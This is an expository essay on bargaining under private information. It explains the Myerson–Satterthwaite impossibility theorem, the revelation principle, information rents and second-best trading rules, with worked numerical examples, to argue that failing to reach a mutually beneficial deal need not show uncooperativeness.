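# Inefficiency under private information: why failing to reach the Pareto frontier need not show uncooperativeness

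## Private valuations and the inference from a lost deal to ill will

Bargaining under private information is a branch of economic theory that studies parties who each know what a deal is worth to themselves but can only estimate what it is worth to the other side. Such parties sometimes fail to reach a deal that both would have welcomed. For example, a seller may own an object she has no use for, while a buyer would pay up to $20 for it. Any price between $0 and $20 would leave both better off, but the seller holds out for more than $80 and the buyer leaves without the object.

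An observer who later learned both figures would probably blame the seller. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The parties could have reached the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.
2. They did not reach it.
3. So at least one of them was unwilling to cooperate, that is, to seek an outcome better for both.

*Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* reports several experiments which found that bargaining positions largely determine how people bargain, yet negotiators mainly explain a counterpart's behavior by personality, such as how cooperative or agreeable the person is. They do this partly because they know too little about the other side's situation to discount the personality explanation. The finding is about bargaining behavior in general rather than failed deals, but an outsider judging a failed deal usually lacks the same information.

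Private information casts doubt on the first premise. The parties could have agreed in the sense that a price existed that suited them both. But each knew only his or her own figure, and may therefore have had no way of bargaining that would find that price and was also worth adopting. The inference to ill will requires that such a way was available.

The modern treatment of the problem began in 1972, when the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentive people have to communicate what they privately know. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), calls this the pivotal moment for the field. Hurwicz looked for procedures under which truthful reporting is each person's best choice whatever the others do. He found that in a standard exchange economy, no such procedure can both leave people free to stay out and always produce Pareto-optimal outcomes,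 as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains. Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* states that there are ordinary exchange economies in which every decentralized procedure that selects Pareto-optimal allocations and lets people decline to trade gives somebody a reason to distort information.

### Valuations, types and beliefs

A small example from Myerson's lecture illustrates all the basic terms. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. The two values are independent, each trader considers the other's two possible values equally likely, and both care only about expected profit.

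A private valuation is what the object is worth to one party, which that party knows and the other can only estimate. A seller with a valuation of $80 knows that she needs a price above $80, but the buyer knows only that her valuation is either $0 or $80.

A party's type is everything it knows privately. The term comes from Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, who illustrated it with two firms competing on price. Each firm's type includes its costs, its financial resources, and how much it has found out about its rival. In the trading example, a trader's type is their valuation, so each trader has two possible types.

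A prior belief is the probability that a party gives to each of the other's possible types before bargaining starts, here one half for each. The seller's asking price depends on what she believes about the buyer's valuation, but also on what she thinks the buyer believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery in which chance draws all the types at once from a distribution that every player knows, and each player sees only his or her own draw. In Myerson's example, the lottery has four outcomes, each with probability one quarter.

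The shared lottery, or common prior, is a strong assumption because two real bargainers may hold beliefs that no single distribution could have produced. Harsanyi extended his theory to some such cases, and *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the relation between equilibrium concepts of this kind and subjective probability theory as controversial. Most results on bilateral trade still assume a common prior.

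### Gains from trade and the frontier

Gains from trade are the buyer's valuation minus the seller's, when that difference is positive. The price has no effect on their size and only divides them. The four equally likely cases look like this:

| Seller's valuation | Buyer's valuation | Gains from trade | Price halfway between the valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
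| $80 | $100 | $20 | $90 |
| $80 | $20 | none | no trade |

If the buyer and seller traded exactly when the buyer valued the object more, the expected gains would be a quarter of $140, or $35. Economists call this amount the first best.

The Pareto frontier depends on the two parties' valuations. If the seller values the item at $0 and the buyer values it at $20, a sale at any price *p* between those values gives the seller *p* and the buyer 20 − *p*, and is on the frontier. Not trading gives both of them nothing and is below it. If the seller values the item at $80 and the buyer values it at $20, not trading is on the frontier, because no price suits both. Someone who sees only that two people failed to trade therefore cannot tell whether they missed a deal that would have benefited both, so the second premise of the inference is also harder to establish than it looks.

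### Mechanisms and what traders want from them

A mechanism is a rule that turns what the parties say or do into an outcome and a payment. A posted price is a mechanism, and so is informal haggling with offers, counteroffers and the option to leave. In Myerson's first example, the buyer and seller each report a valuation to a mediator. If the buyer's report is higher, the object is sold at the price halfway between the two reports, so if the seller reports $80 and the buyer reports $100, the price is $90.

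Budget balance means that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. The split-the-difference plan is budget balanced because the buyer pays $90 and the seller receives $90. A plan in which the buyer paid $80 and the seller received $100 would need $20 from an outsider.

Individual rationality means that each party, knowing its own valuation, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A rule that made every seller give up the object for $50 would fail this test, because a seller who valued it at $80 would lose $30. A trader can still lose in a particular case under a rule that passes. For example, a buyer with a valuation of $100 could rationally agree to pay $110 half the time and $50 half the time, since she gains $20 on average. The test applies when each party knows its own valuation but not the other's, which is only one of the stages at which one can judge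 a rule.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each party's best choice when the other reports honestly. This condition is weaker than Hurwicz's, which required honesty to be best whatever the other party did. The split-the-difference plan fails even the weaker condition. Suppose the buyer is honest and the seller's valuation is $0. If she reports it truthfully, she sells for $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an average of $30. If she claims $80, she loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer at $90, for an average of $45.

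So an honest buyer cannot count on an honest seller. To predict what the traders will do instead, economists use Bayesian equilibrium, which is a plan of action for every type of every party such that each type does as well as it can, given its beliefs and the others' plans. In one equilibrium of the split-the-difference plan, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer tells the truth. A buyer with a valuation of $100 pays $90 and gains $10, but she would lose the deal if she understated her valuation. A buyer with a valuation of $20 has no reason to overstate, because she would then pay $90 for something worth $20 to her.

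In this equilibrium a seller at $0 and a buyer at $20 never trade, which is the failed deal described at the start. Holding out was the seller's best choice given what she knew, and she would have made it even if she had no wish to harm the buyer. The same deal would fail if she could instead name a single take-it-or-leave-it price. A price of $20 would bring her $20 for certain, while a price just under $100 would sell half the time and bring her almost $50 on average, so she would choose the higher price and lose the $20 buyer.

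Across all four cases, the equilibrium yields expected gains of $30 out of a possible $35. The plan also has a worse equilibrium, in which a seller at $0 and a buyer at $100 each misreport with probability 0.6 and expected gains fall to $20. The objection that the seller should have told the truth is a complaint about concealment, and it needs a different argument from the one that starts from the lost deal.

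### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes it possible to determine whether any bargaining procedure could have saved the deal without checking the unlimited number of procedures one at a time. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an incentive-compatible rule with the same outcomes, in which the parties only report their types and do so honestly.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, start from an equilibrium of a bargaining game between a buyer and a seller. A mediator asks each trader in confidence for their valuation, works out what a trader with that valuation would have done in the equilibrium, does it on the trader's behalf, and carries out any resulting sale and payment. If a trader could gain by reporting a false valuation, the same trader could have gained in the original game by acting as if that valuation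 were true. No such gain is possible in an equilibrium, so honest reporting is optimal under the mediator's rule.

In Myerson's example, a mediator can copy the equilibrium where the seller always claims $80 by replacing any report from her with $80. The new rule is to trade at $90 if the buyer reports $100 and not to trade otherwise. The seller can now be honest because her report changes nothing, and the buyer can be honest for the same reasons as before. The $0 seller and the $20 buyer still fail to trade, even though both tell the truth. The revelation principle shows that any equilibrium can be described as one with honest reports, but it does not recover the gains that the equilibrium loses.

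The revelation principle is useful for proving limits. If no incentive-compatible rule can achieve some result, then no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure can achieve it, however many rounds of offers, threats or friendly conversation the procedure allows. According to the Royal Swedish Academy's survey, economists do not intend these honest-reporting rules as descriptions of real institutions. The survey also cautions that a mechanism may have several equilibria, some of them poor, so the existence of a good equilibrium does not guarantee that people will play it.

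### The uniform example

When each trader has only two possible types, much depends on the particular numbers chosen. The standard example in the literature uses continuous valuations instead. The seller's valuation *s* and the buyer's valuation *b* are independent, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where 1 can be read as $100. Each trader knows his or her own valuation and the distribution of the other's.

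Each possible pair of traders corresponds to a point in a square, with *s* along the bottom and *b* up the side. Trade benefits both parties when *b* is greater than *s*. These points fill the half of the square above the diagonal, so trade is worthwhile in half of all cases.

If the buyer's valuation is *b*, only sellers with valuations below *b* should sell, and the gains *b* − *s*, added up over those sellers, come to *b*²/2. Averaging this over all buyers gives a first best of 1/6, or about $16.67 per meeting, counting the meetings in which no trade should occur. Myerson and Satterthwaite's figures give the same answer, because the buyer values the object more half the time, and the expected difference is then 1/3.

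Traders who named their true valuations and split the difference would realize all the gains from trade. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Academy's account for general readers, explains why they will not be this honest. A seller who asks slightly more than her valuation loses only the sales on which she would have earned almost nothing, and she gets a better price on all the rest. Suppose the seller's valuation is $40 and the buyer bids his true valuation. If she asks $41, the price rises by 50 cents in the 59% of cases where a sale still takes place, which gains her 29.5 cents on average. She loses the sales to buyers with valuations between $40 and $41, who turn up 1% of the time and would have earned her about 25 cents each, so her average loss is a quarter of a cent.

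By the same calculation, her best ask against an honest buyer is much higher, at $60. That raises her expected profit from $9 to $12 but rules out a sale to anyone whose valuation is between $40 and $60. Economists call this shading, and the buyer likewise has a reason to bid below his valuation. A better rule than splitting the difference can reduce the loss but cannot remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule attains the full 1/6 if traders must enter voluntarily and no outside money is added.

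## Why no voluntary trading rule is always efficient

Before 1983, economists knew of two ways to make self-interested traders reveal their valuations and trade whenever trade was worthwhile. One required outside money, and the other required some people to take part even though they expected to lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in a sale between one buyer and one seller, every efficient rule has at least one of these defects.

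### Two earlier schemes

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from all its suppliers and resells it to all its users. To set efficient quantities, the agency must know what each extra unit costs a supplier and what it is worth to a user. Traders who can influence the price have a reason to misreport these figures. Vickrey's remedy was to pay a supplier, for each successive unit, the price that the market would have reached if he had stopped at that unit, and to charge users by the same rule in reverse. A supplier who understates what he can deliver then loses more in payments than he saves in costs, and one who overstates it must deliver units that cost him more than he is paid for them.

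Each trader now does best by reporting honestly, and the quantities traded are efficient, but the agency pays out more than it takes in. Vickrey looked for ways to shrink the deficit, but as far as he could see, each one either relied on outside knowledge of the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again.

In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* removed the deficit by requiring only incentive compatibility, which means that honesty must be each trader's best choice on average when the others are honest. Vickrey's payments meet a stricter condition, that honesty is best whatever the others report. Under the 1979 rule, each participant receives the average benefit that their report brings to the others, and the others pay for it, so the payments always sum to zero.

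In the uniform example, where 1 stands for $100, the object changes hands under their construction if the buyer reports the higher valuation. Whether or not the object changes hands, the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2, where *b* is the buyer's report and *s* is the seller's. The fixed 1/4 is chosen here to treat the two sides alike. If the buyer reports $70 and the seller $40, the payment is $41.50.

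Suppose the buyer's true valuation is *b* and he reports *r*. He gets the object with probability *r*, because that is the share of sellers with valuations below *r*, and he pays *r*²/2 + 1/12 on average. His expected gain is *br* − *r*²/2 − 1/12, which is largest when *r* equals *b*, so he does best by reporting honestly. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and no outsider contributes money.

However, an honest buyer expects to gain *b*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if his valuation is below about $41. A buyer who has no use for the object never receives it and still expects to pay $8.33. Sellers with valuations above about $59 also expect to lose. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet did not require that participants be willing to join. If these buyers and sellers may stay out, they will, and every worthwhile trade that involves one of them will be lost.

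### The theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who may acquire it for money. They assume the following:

- The two valuations are independent, so neither trader's own valuation is a clue to the other's.
- Each valuation lies in a known interval and has a continuous, positive probability density there. There are no gaps in the interval, and no single valuation has a probability of its own.
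- The two intervals overlap by more than a single point. Trade is then worthwhile for some pairs of traders and not for others.
- Both traders are risk neutral, and each one's payoff is the value of the object, if they have it, plus or minus money.
- Each trader, knowing his or her own valuation, must expect at least to break even.
- The seller receives what the buyer pays, and no outsider adds money.

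Under these assumptions, no incentive-compatible rule transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does (the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem). By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure does so either.

According to lecture notes on Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (*JET*, 1983), the paper also implicitly assumes that the traders cannot prove their valuations to each other, so any trader can pretend to have a different one.

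The theorem is stronger because it requires little of the rule. Honesty only has to be best on average, so the theorem also covers rules under which honesty is best in every case. Traders only have to break even on average, so it also covers rules under which nobody ever loses. The theorem still holds if a broker may keep some of the buyer's money but may not add any.

Laffont and Maskin had already found a similar conflict between efficiency and voluntary participation in decisions about public goods. Their method required the efficient quantity to vary smoothly with people's preferences. In a sale the object either changes hands or stays with the seller, so Myerson and Satterthwaite needed a different proof.

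### Why both traders need the whole gain

Suppose everyone knows that the seller values the object at $40, and only the buyer's valuation is private. Offering the buyer the object at $40 is then efficient. He accepts exactly when he values it more than the seller does, and she does not lose. At a higher price, such as $50, a buyer who valued it at $45 would refuse. Charging him according to his reported valuation would not help, because he would report whichever valuation got him the object at the lowest price. So for trade to be always efficient, the buyer has to receive the entire gain.

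The same reasoning applies if everyone knows that the buyer's valuation is $70 and only the seller's is private. Efficiency then requires offering the seller $70, which gives her the entire gain from trade.

When both valuations are private, each trader must receive the entire gain from the trade to have no reason to lie, and the trade doesn't produce enough to give both that much. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, explain this with a broker who must complete every worthwhile trade and no others. If the seller reports a valuation of $40 and the buyer reports $70, the broker charges the buyer $40 and pays the seller $70. Each report affects whether the sale takes place but not that trader's own price, so neither trader has any reason to lie. Each trader gains $30, which is the entire gain from the trade, so the broker loses $30.

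The broker's total losses therefore equal the total gains from trade. This explains the deficit in this particular scheme but does not rule out another scheme without one. In the uniform example, the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule also keeps the traders honest, and it runs no deficit. The proof has to show that eliminating the deficit always leaves some trader so much worse off that they would refuse to take part.

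### What honest traders must expect to gain

The proof starts from the fact that a trader can imitate another trader with a slightly different valuation. Suppose one seller values the good at $40 and another values it at $41. If the $40 seller claims $41, she sells as often as the $41 seller and on the same terms, but the good she gives up is worth $1 less to her than to the $41 seller. She will therefore report her true valuation only if her expected gain from doing so is at least the $41 seller's expected gain plus $1 times the $41 seller's chance of selling.

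The $41 seller could also claim $40. To keep her honest, the difference between their gains must be no more than $1 times the $40 seller's chance of selling. For any two valuations *s* and *t*, with *t* the higher, the two conditions are:

(*t* − *s*) × *p*₁(*s*) ≥ *U*₁(*s*) − *U*₁(*t*) ≥ (*t* − *s*) × *p*₁(*t*)

Here *U*₁ is a seller's expected gain and *p*₁ is her probability of selling, which both depend on her valuation. The inequalities imply that a seller with a higher valuation cannot sell more often than one with a lower valuation. As the two valuations approach each other, the upper and lower limits meet, so a small drop in a seller's valuation raises her expected gain by the size of the drop times her probability of selling.

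Adding up these small steps, starting from the seller with the highest possible valuation, gives the expected gain of every other seller:

*U*₁(*s*) = *U*₁(highest valuation) + the integral of *p*₁ from *s* to the highest valuation

For buyers the steps run upward from the lowest valuation, because a buyer who values the object more can imitate one who values it less:

*U*₂(*b*) = *U*₂(lowest valuation) + the integral of *p*₂ from the lowest valuation to *b*

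So once a rule settles which pairs trade, it also settles how much more one seller expects to gain than another. The designer can still choose the payments, but changing them can only raise or lower every seller's expected gain by the same amount, and likewise for buyers. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) calls this payoff equivalence and proves it for much more general problems, including sales of several different objects.

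The argument works only if the possible valuations form intervals without gaps. Krishna and Perry give an example of an auction in which one bidder's valuation lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The seller can charge every bidder type in the higher range an extra 1/6 without creating a reason to misreport, because the nearest valuation in the lower range is too far away. If valuations between 1 and 2 were also possible, the extra charge would give some bidders a reason to misreport.

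### Information rents

In the uniform example, an efficient rule lets a seller with valuation *s* sell to every buyer who values the good more than she does, so her probability of selling is 1 − *s*. Her expected gain must then exceed that of the seller at $100 by (1 − *s*)²/2. For a seller at $40, this is $18, so an efficient rule has to give her at least twice the $9 she expected from honestly splitting the difference with an honest buyer. Even when she asked that buyer for her best price, she expected only $12.

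This extra gain is an information rent, the profit a trader makes because she could pretend to have a different valuation. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, notes that the size of the rent depends on how much trade the private information can influence. A seller with a valuation of $40 earns a large rent under the efficient rule because she could imitate sellers with valuations of $50, $60 and $70, who also sell fairly often. A rule under which those sellers traded less often could pay her less.

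Under an efficient rule, the seller's rent averages 1/6, or $16.67 per meeting. The buyer's rent, *b*²/2, has the same average. The traders must therefore expect to gain $33.33 between them, even if the seller at $100 and the buyer at $0 gain nothing. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only $16.67. In McAfee's description of the theorem, the two sides' information rents together exceed the total gains from efficient trade.

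This completes the proof for the uniform example. The missing $16.67 must come either from an outsider or from traders who were only breaking even. The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule takes $8.33 from each side, so the buyer at $0 and the seller at $100 each expect to lose that amount.

### The general condition

To extend the proof to other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how much rent each trade adds. Suppose a rule gives sellers with valuations near *s* a slightly better chance of selling. All sellers with lower valuations can imitate them, so their expected gains must rise too. Let *F*₁(*s*) be the share of sellers with valuations below *s*, and let *f*₁(*s*) be the density of sellers at *s*. Each additional sale by a seller near *s* then adds *F*₁(*s*)/*f*₁(*s*) to the average rent. Similarly, each additional purchase by a buyer near *b* raises the rents of all buyers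 with higher valuations and adds (1 − *F*₂(*b*))/*f*₂(*b*).

One can therefore charge each trade for the rents it causes by adjusting the two valuations:

- The buyer's virtual valuation is *b* − (1 − *F*₂(*b*))/*f*₂(*b*), which is lower than his true valuation.
- The seller's virtual valuation is *s* + *F*₁(*s*)/*f*₁(*s*), which is higher than hers.

Since there is no outside money, the two traders' expected gains must add up to the expected gains from trade. Subtracting the rents leaves whatever remains for the seller with the highest valuation and the buyer with the lowest:

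*U*₁(highest valuation) + *U*₂(lowest valuation) = the expected value of *p*(*s*, *b*) × (buyer's virtual valuation − seller's virtual valuation)

Here *p*(*s*, *b*) is the probability that a seller with valuation *s* and a buyer with valuation *b* trade. The seller and buyer on the left-hand side gain less than any other seller or buyer, so if they are willing to take part, everyone is. They are willing only if neither expects to lose, which means the right-hand side must be at least zero.

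Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the converse. Suppose the right-hand side is at least zero, the chance of trade never rises with the seller's valuation, and it never falls with the buyer's. Then some set of payments makes the rule honest and voluntary. An efficient rule always has this pattern of trade, so whether such payments exist for it depends only on whether the right-hand side is at least zero.

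Bulow and Roberts connect virtual valuations to ordinary price theory. A monopolist who wants to sell one more unit must lower the price for everyone who would have paid more, so the extra revenue is less than the price. The buyer's virtual valuation is this marginal revenue. The seller's virtual valuation is the marginal cost to a sole purchaser, who must pay all existing suppliers more to attract another one. The inequality requires marginal revenue to be at least as large as marginal cost, on average, over all the trades that take place.

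In the uniform example, the buyer's virtual valuation is 2*b* − 1 and the seller's is 2*s*. A buyer who values the object at $70 therefore has a virtual valuation of $40, and a seller who values it at $40 has one of $80. A trade between them creates a gain of $30 but contributes −$40 to the condition, because allowing it would let other traders claim rents. A trade contributes positively only if the buyer values the object at over $50 more than the seller does.

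Among pairs who trade, the buyer's valuation must therefore exceed the seller's by at least $50 on average. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average would be only $33.33. Myerson and Satterthwaite emphasize that the $50 requirement applies however the traders bargain, as long as they play an equilibrium and either could have refused to participate.

### Why the condition fails whenever the ranges overlap

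The last step is to evaluate the condition for an efficient rule with any distributions. In the uniform example, a buyer at $70 trades with every seller below $70. These sellers' virtual valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $140 and average $70, as if each seller received the buyer's full valuation. Similarly, a seller at $40 trades with every buyer above $40. These buyers' virtual valuations run from −$20 to $100 and average $40, as if each buyer paid only the seller's valuation.

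These are the prices that the broker had to offer. The pattern does not depend on the uniform distribution. Because *s* × *f*₁(*s*) + *F*₁(*s*) is the derivative of *s* × *F*₁(*s*), its sum over all sellers below *b* is *b* × *F*₁(*b*). Dividing by *F*₁(*b*), the share of sellers below *b*, gives an average of *b*. So when the two ranges coincide, the condition under an efficient rule equals minus the first best, because it reduces to the average of *s* − *b* over all meetings, counting those without a worthwhile trade as zero.

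If the ranges overlap only partly, the sum is less negative. A buyer may have a valuation above that of any possible seller, for example. The rule then needs to pay the seller only her highest possible valuation, since every seller would accept that. Similarly, a seller whose valuation is below that of any possible buyer can sell at the lowest buyer's valuation. Allowing for both cases, Myerson and Satterthwaite obtain:

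*U*₁(highest valuation) + *U*₂(lowest valuation) = −∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) *F*₁(*t*) d*t*

The integral runs over the overlap, from the buyer's lowest valuation to the seller's highest. The expression inside it is the probability that the seller's valuation is below *t* and the buyer's is above it, so that both would accept *t* as a price. Since the densities are positive, this probability is positive everywhere inside the overlap. The right-hand side is therefore negative, so either the seller with the highest valuation or the buyer with the lowest must expect to lose. An efficient rule without outside money therefore cannot be voluntary for both.

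Krishna and Perry reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They show that among all efficient rules that are honest and voluntary, a generalization of Vickrey's scheme collects the largest expected payments from every participant. In a sale between one buyer and one seller, its payments are the same as the broker's, so the buyer pays the seller's valuation and the seller receives the buyer's valuation. If this scheme runs a deficit, every other such rule does too.

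### The smallest subsidy

The same integral is the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade voluntary. In the uniform example, it is the integral of *t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or $16.67 per meeting. This equals the entire expected gain from efficient trade.

The outsider could keep the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule and pay each trader $8.33 to take part. A buyer who values the good at $0 and a seller who values it at $100 would then expect to break even, and everyone else would expect a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the minimum subsidy is the same if the payment depends on the outcome, for instance if the outsider pays only when a sale takes place.

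Because McAfee writes the first best as an integral of the same expression over all possible prices, it is easy to compare it with the subsidy. The subsidy leaves out the prices that lie outside the overlap. Suppose the seller's valuation is uniform between $0 and $100, and the buyer's is uniform over a range that is equally wide but may lie higher:

| Buyer's range | Meetings in which trade is worthwhile | First best per meeting | Smallest subsidy per meeting |
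|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 | 50% | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| $50 to $150 | 87.5% | $52.08 | $27.08 |
| $90 to $190 | 99.5% | $90.02 | $9.02 |
| $100 to $200 | 100% | $100.00 | none |

Moving the buyer's range upward raises the subsidy by making any given price in the overlap more likely to suit both traders, but lowers it by shrinking the overlap. When the ranges only touch, the traders can always agree on a price of $100 and neither can gain by misreporting, so no subsidy is needed. But if the buyer values the good less than the seller does in even one meeting in 200, full efficiency requires a subsidy of $9.02 per meeting.

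The subsidy is the cost of eliminating the inefficiency, and it may be much larger than the gains the traders lose without it. In the $90 to $190 case, a fixed price of $100 would exclude only the buyers with valuations below $100, and the lost gains would average $4.52 per meeting. The subsidy also goes to the traders, so it isn't lost. Vickrey still doubted that a government could ever justify running his scheme in full, because taxes are costly to collect and distort other decisions.

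### The reach of the theorem

The theorem covers every equilibrium of every bargaining game that satisfies the assumptions. When bargaining takes time, the inefficiency may be delay rather than a sale that never happens. McAfee cites work by Ausubel and Deneckere in which the traders eventually complete every worthwhile trade, but they lose value by waiting and do no better overall than the theorem allows.

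Under the theorem, a particular pair of traders may still have had a way to make a deal. If the seller's valuation is $40 and the buyer's is $70, a fixed price of $55 would work. But the same price would fail for a seller at $60 and a buyer at $90, who also have $30 to gain. Someone who knows both valuations can always name a price that suits the pair, while the traders must choose a way of bargaining before either knows the other's valuation. They could bargain over which price or procedure to use, but that would be the first stage of a larger bargaining game, which the theorem also covers.

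So a lost deal does not by itself show ill will, because self-interested traders have no procedure that finds a suitable price in every case where one exists. A given deal may still have failed because the traders used an unnecessarily wasteful procedure, or because one of them made a mistake or acted out of spite.

The theorem also doesn't limit what traders can achieve outside equilibrium. Honest traders who split the difference would still capture all the gains from trade, even though each could earn more by shading their offer. Real people may be more honest than the model's traders, or they may shade too much and lose more deals than they would in any equilibrium.

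Each trader in the model seeks only to maximize his or her own expected gain. Neither wants to hurt the other, and neither would give anything up to help. A trader who put some weight on the other's profit would evaluate offers differently, so the calculation of the rents would have to change for that trader.

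## The most that self-interested traders can achieve

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that some worthwhile deals must fail, but not how many. The number matters for judging a failed deal, because better bargaining can prevent only the losses beyond those the theorem makes unavoidable. Economists use the term "second best" for the largest expected gains that traders can reach under an incentive-compatible, individually rational rule without outside money.

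### A rule that cancels good deals

In Myerson's example with two possible valuations per trader, the equilibrium where the seller always claims $80 yields $30 of a possible $35. A mediator can raise this to $33.33, or 95% of the first best, with the following rule:

| Seller's report | Buyer's report | Chance of a sale | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | certain | $50 |
| $0 | $20 | 5 in 6 | $20 |
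| $80 | $100 | 5 in 6 | $80 |
| $80 | $20 | none | no trade |

The mediator cancels one in six of the sales that would create a gain of $20. If the mediator always completed these sales, an honest buyer with a valuation of $100 would gain $50 from a $0 seller and $20 from an $80 seller, for an average of $35. If he claimed a valuation of $20 instead, he would lose the sale with the $80 seller but pay the $0 seller only $20, for an average gain of $40. With the cancellations, his expected gain is $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. The same calculation applies to a seller with a valuation of $0.

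Without outside money, no voluntary rule yields more than $33.33 in this example. So even under the best rule, the $0 seller and the $20 buyer fail to trade one time in six, although both are honest. The mediator must also carry out the cancellations he announced, even though he knows that each cancelled sale would have created a gain. If the traders expected him to relent, the $100 buyer would again claim a value of $20.

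### Which deals to give up

With continuous valuations, the best rule follows from the constraint in the theorem's proof. The buyer's virtual valuation minus the seller's must average at least zero over all meetings, counting those without a sale as zero. A sale raises this average if the buyer's virtual valuation is higher than the seller's and lowers it if it is lower, so sales that raise the average allow for some that lower it.

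In the uniform example, a sale between a $40 seller and a $70 buyer gains $30 and draws $40 from the budget, a gain of 75 cents per dollar drawn. A sale between a $60 seller and an $80 buyer gains $20 and draws $60, or 33 cents per dollar. The best rule excludes sales, starting with those that gain the least per dollar drawn, until the budget balances.

To find this rule in general, Myerson and Satterthwaite attach a price λ to each dollar of the budget and maximize the expected value of:

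*p*(*s*, *b*) × [(*b* − *s*) + λ × (buyer's virtual valuation − seller's virtual valuation)]

A pair should trade exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive. Dividing it by 1 + λ and writing α for λ/(1 + λ) gives the second-best rule, under which a sale takes place when:

*b* − α(1 − *F*₂(*b*))/*f*₂(*b*) ≥ *s* + α*F*₁(*s*)/*f*₁(*s*)

At α = 0, every worthwhile trade takes place, and the theorem shows that the budget is in deficit. At α = 1, the only remaining sales are those that do not draw on the budget, so there is no deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that the balance rises continuously from α = 0 to α = 1 if each trader's virtual valuation rises with the true one. The budget therefore balances exactly at some value of α, and the rule with that α is the second best. If a virtual valuation falls over part of its range, the calculation needs an extra step that Myerson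 developed for auctions.

The rule with α = 1 is also the one a profit-seeking broker would choose if the traders could deal only through him, because he would keep the budget surplus as profit.

### The second best in the uniform example

With uniform valuations, the condition for a sale simplifies to *b* − *s* ≥ α/(1 + α), so the best rule allows a sale whenever the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least some amount *m*.

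The budget balances when the valuations of the pairs who trade differ by exactly $50 on average. With a minimum of *m*, the average difference is *m* + (1 − *m*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *m* is 1/4. The buyer must therefore value the object at least $25 more than the seller does, and α is 1/3. It follows that:

- A sale takes place in 9/32 of all meetings, or 28.1%, although trade is worthwhile in 50%.
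- Expected gains are 9/64, or $14.06 per meeting, which is 84.4% of the first best.
- 43.75% of mutually beneficial deals fail.

The traders lose a much larger share of the deals than of the gains because the least valuable deals are the ones that fail. The failed deals would have created an average gain of $11.90, compared with $50 for the completed deals.

In this setting, a failed deal worth less than $25 is not evidence of poor bargaining or ill will, because traders following the second-best rule would also have missed it. A failed deal worth $40 shows that the traders were not following that rule, but they may have had no better procedure available, or each may have expected the other to behave differently.

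### An auction that reaches the second best

The second-best rule does not need a mediator who knows the formula. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson study the split-the-difference plan as an auction with sealed offers, which both traders shade. With uniform valuations, the following offers are an equilibrium:

- The seller asks 2/3 of her valuation plus $25.
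- The buyer bids 2/3 of his valuation plus $8.33.

For example, a seller who values the item at $40 asks $51.67. If she asked $1 more, the price would rise by 50 cents in the 35% of meetings that still ended in a sale, which would gain her 17.5 cents on average. But she would lose the 1.5% of buyers who bid between $51.67 and $52.67. Each would have earned her about $11.67, so she would also lose 17.5 cents on average. She therefore has no reason to change her ask.

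A buyer at $70 bids $55, so these two trade at $53.33. In general, the bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by $25 or more, as the second-best rule requires. Sellers above $75 ask for more than any buyer bids, and buyers below $25 bid less than any seller asks, so these traders never trade and gain nothing. The seller at $100 and the buyer at $0 gain exactly zero under the rule, so the constraint has no slack. Myerson and Satterthwaite conclude that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game yields higher expected gains in the uniform example.

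If the seller's valuation is $60 and the buyer's is $80, the seller asks $65, the buyer bids $61.67, and there is no sale. Once they see each other's offers, both can work out that they missed a gain of $20. A right to reopen the bargaining would not raise the average gain above $14.06, because traders who expected a second round would make different first offers. Two traders who walk away from a deal they know is worthwhile may therefore be sticking to a procedure that serves them well on average.

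### Worse equilibria of the same auction

The linear offers are best for each trader only if the other uses them too, and the auction has many other equilibria. Leininger, Linhart and Radner's *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for uniform valuations, one in which offers change smoothly with valuations and another in which they move in steps.

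The simplest step equilibrium has a single acceptable price, such as $50. Sellers with valuations below $50 ask for $50, and all others ask for $100. Buyers with valuations above $50 bid $50, and all others bid $0. A seller who asked for slightly more than $50 would lose every sale, and one who asked for slightly less would get a lower price without finding more buyers.

Any other price between $0 and $100 can play the same role. If the traders settle on $10, only sellers below $10 are willing to sell, and expected gains fall to $4.50 per meeting. There is even an equilibrium without trade, in which every seller asks for $100 and every buyer bids $0, since neither trader can gain by changing only their own offer.

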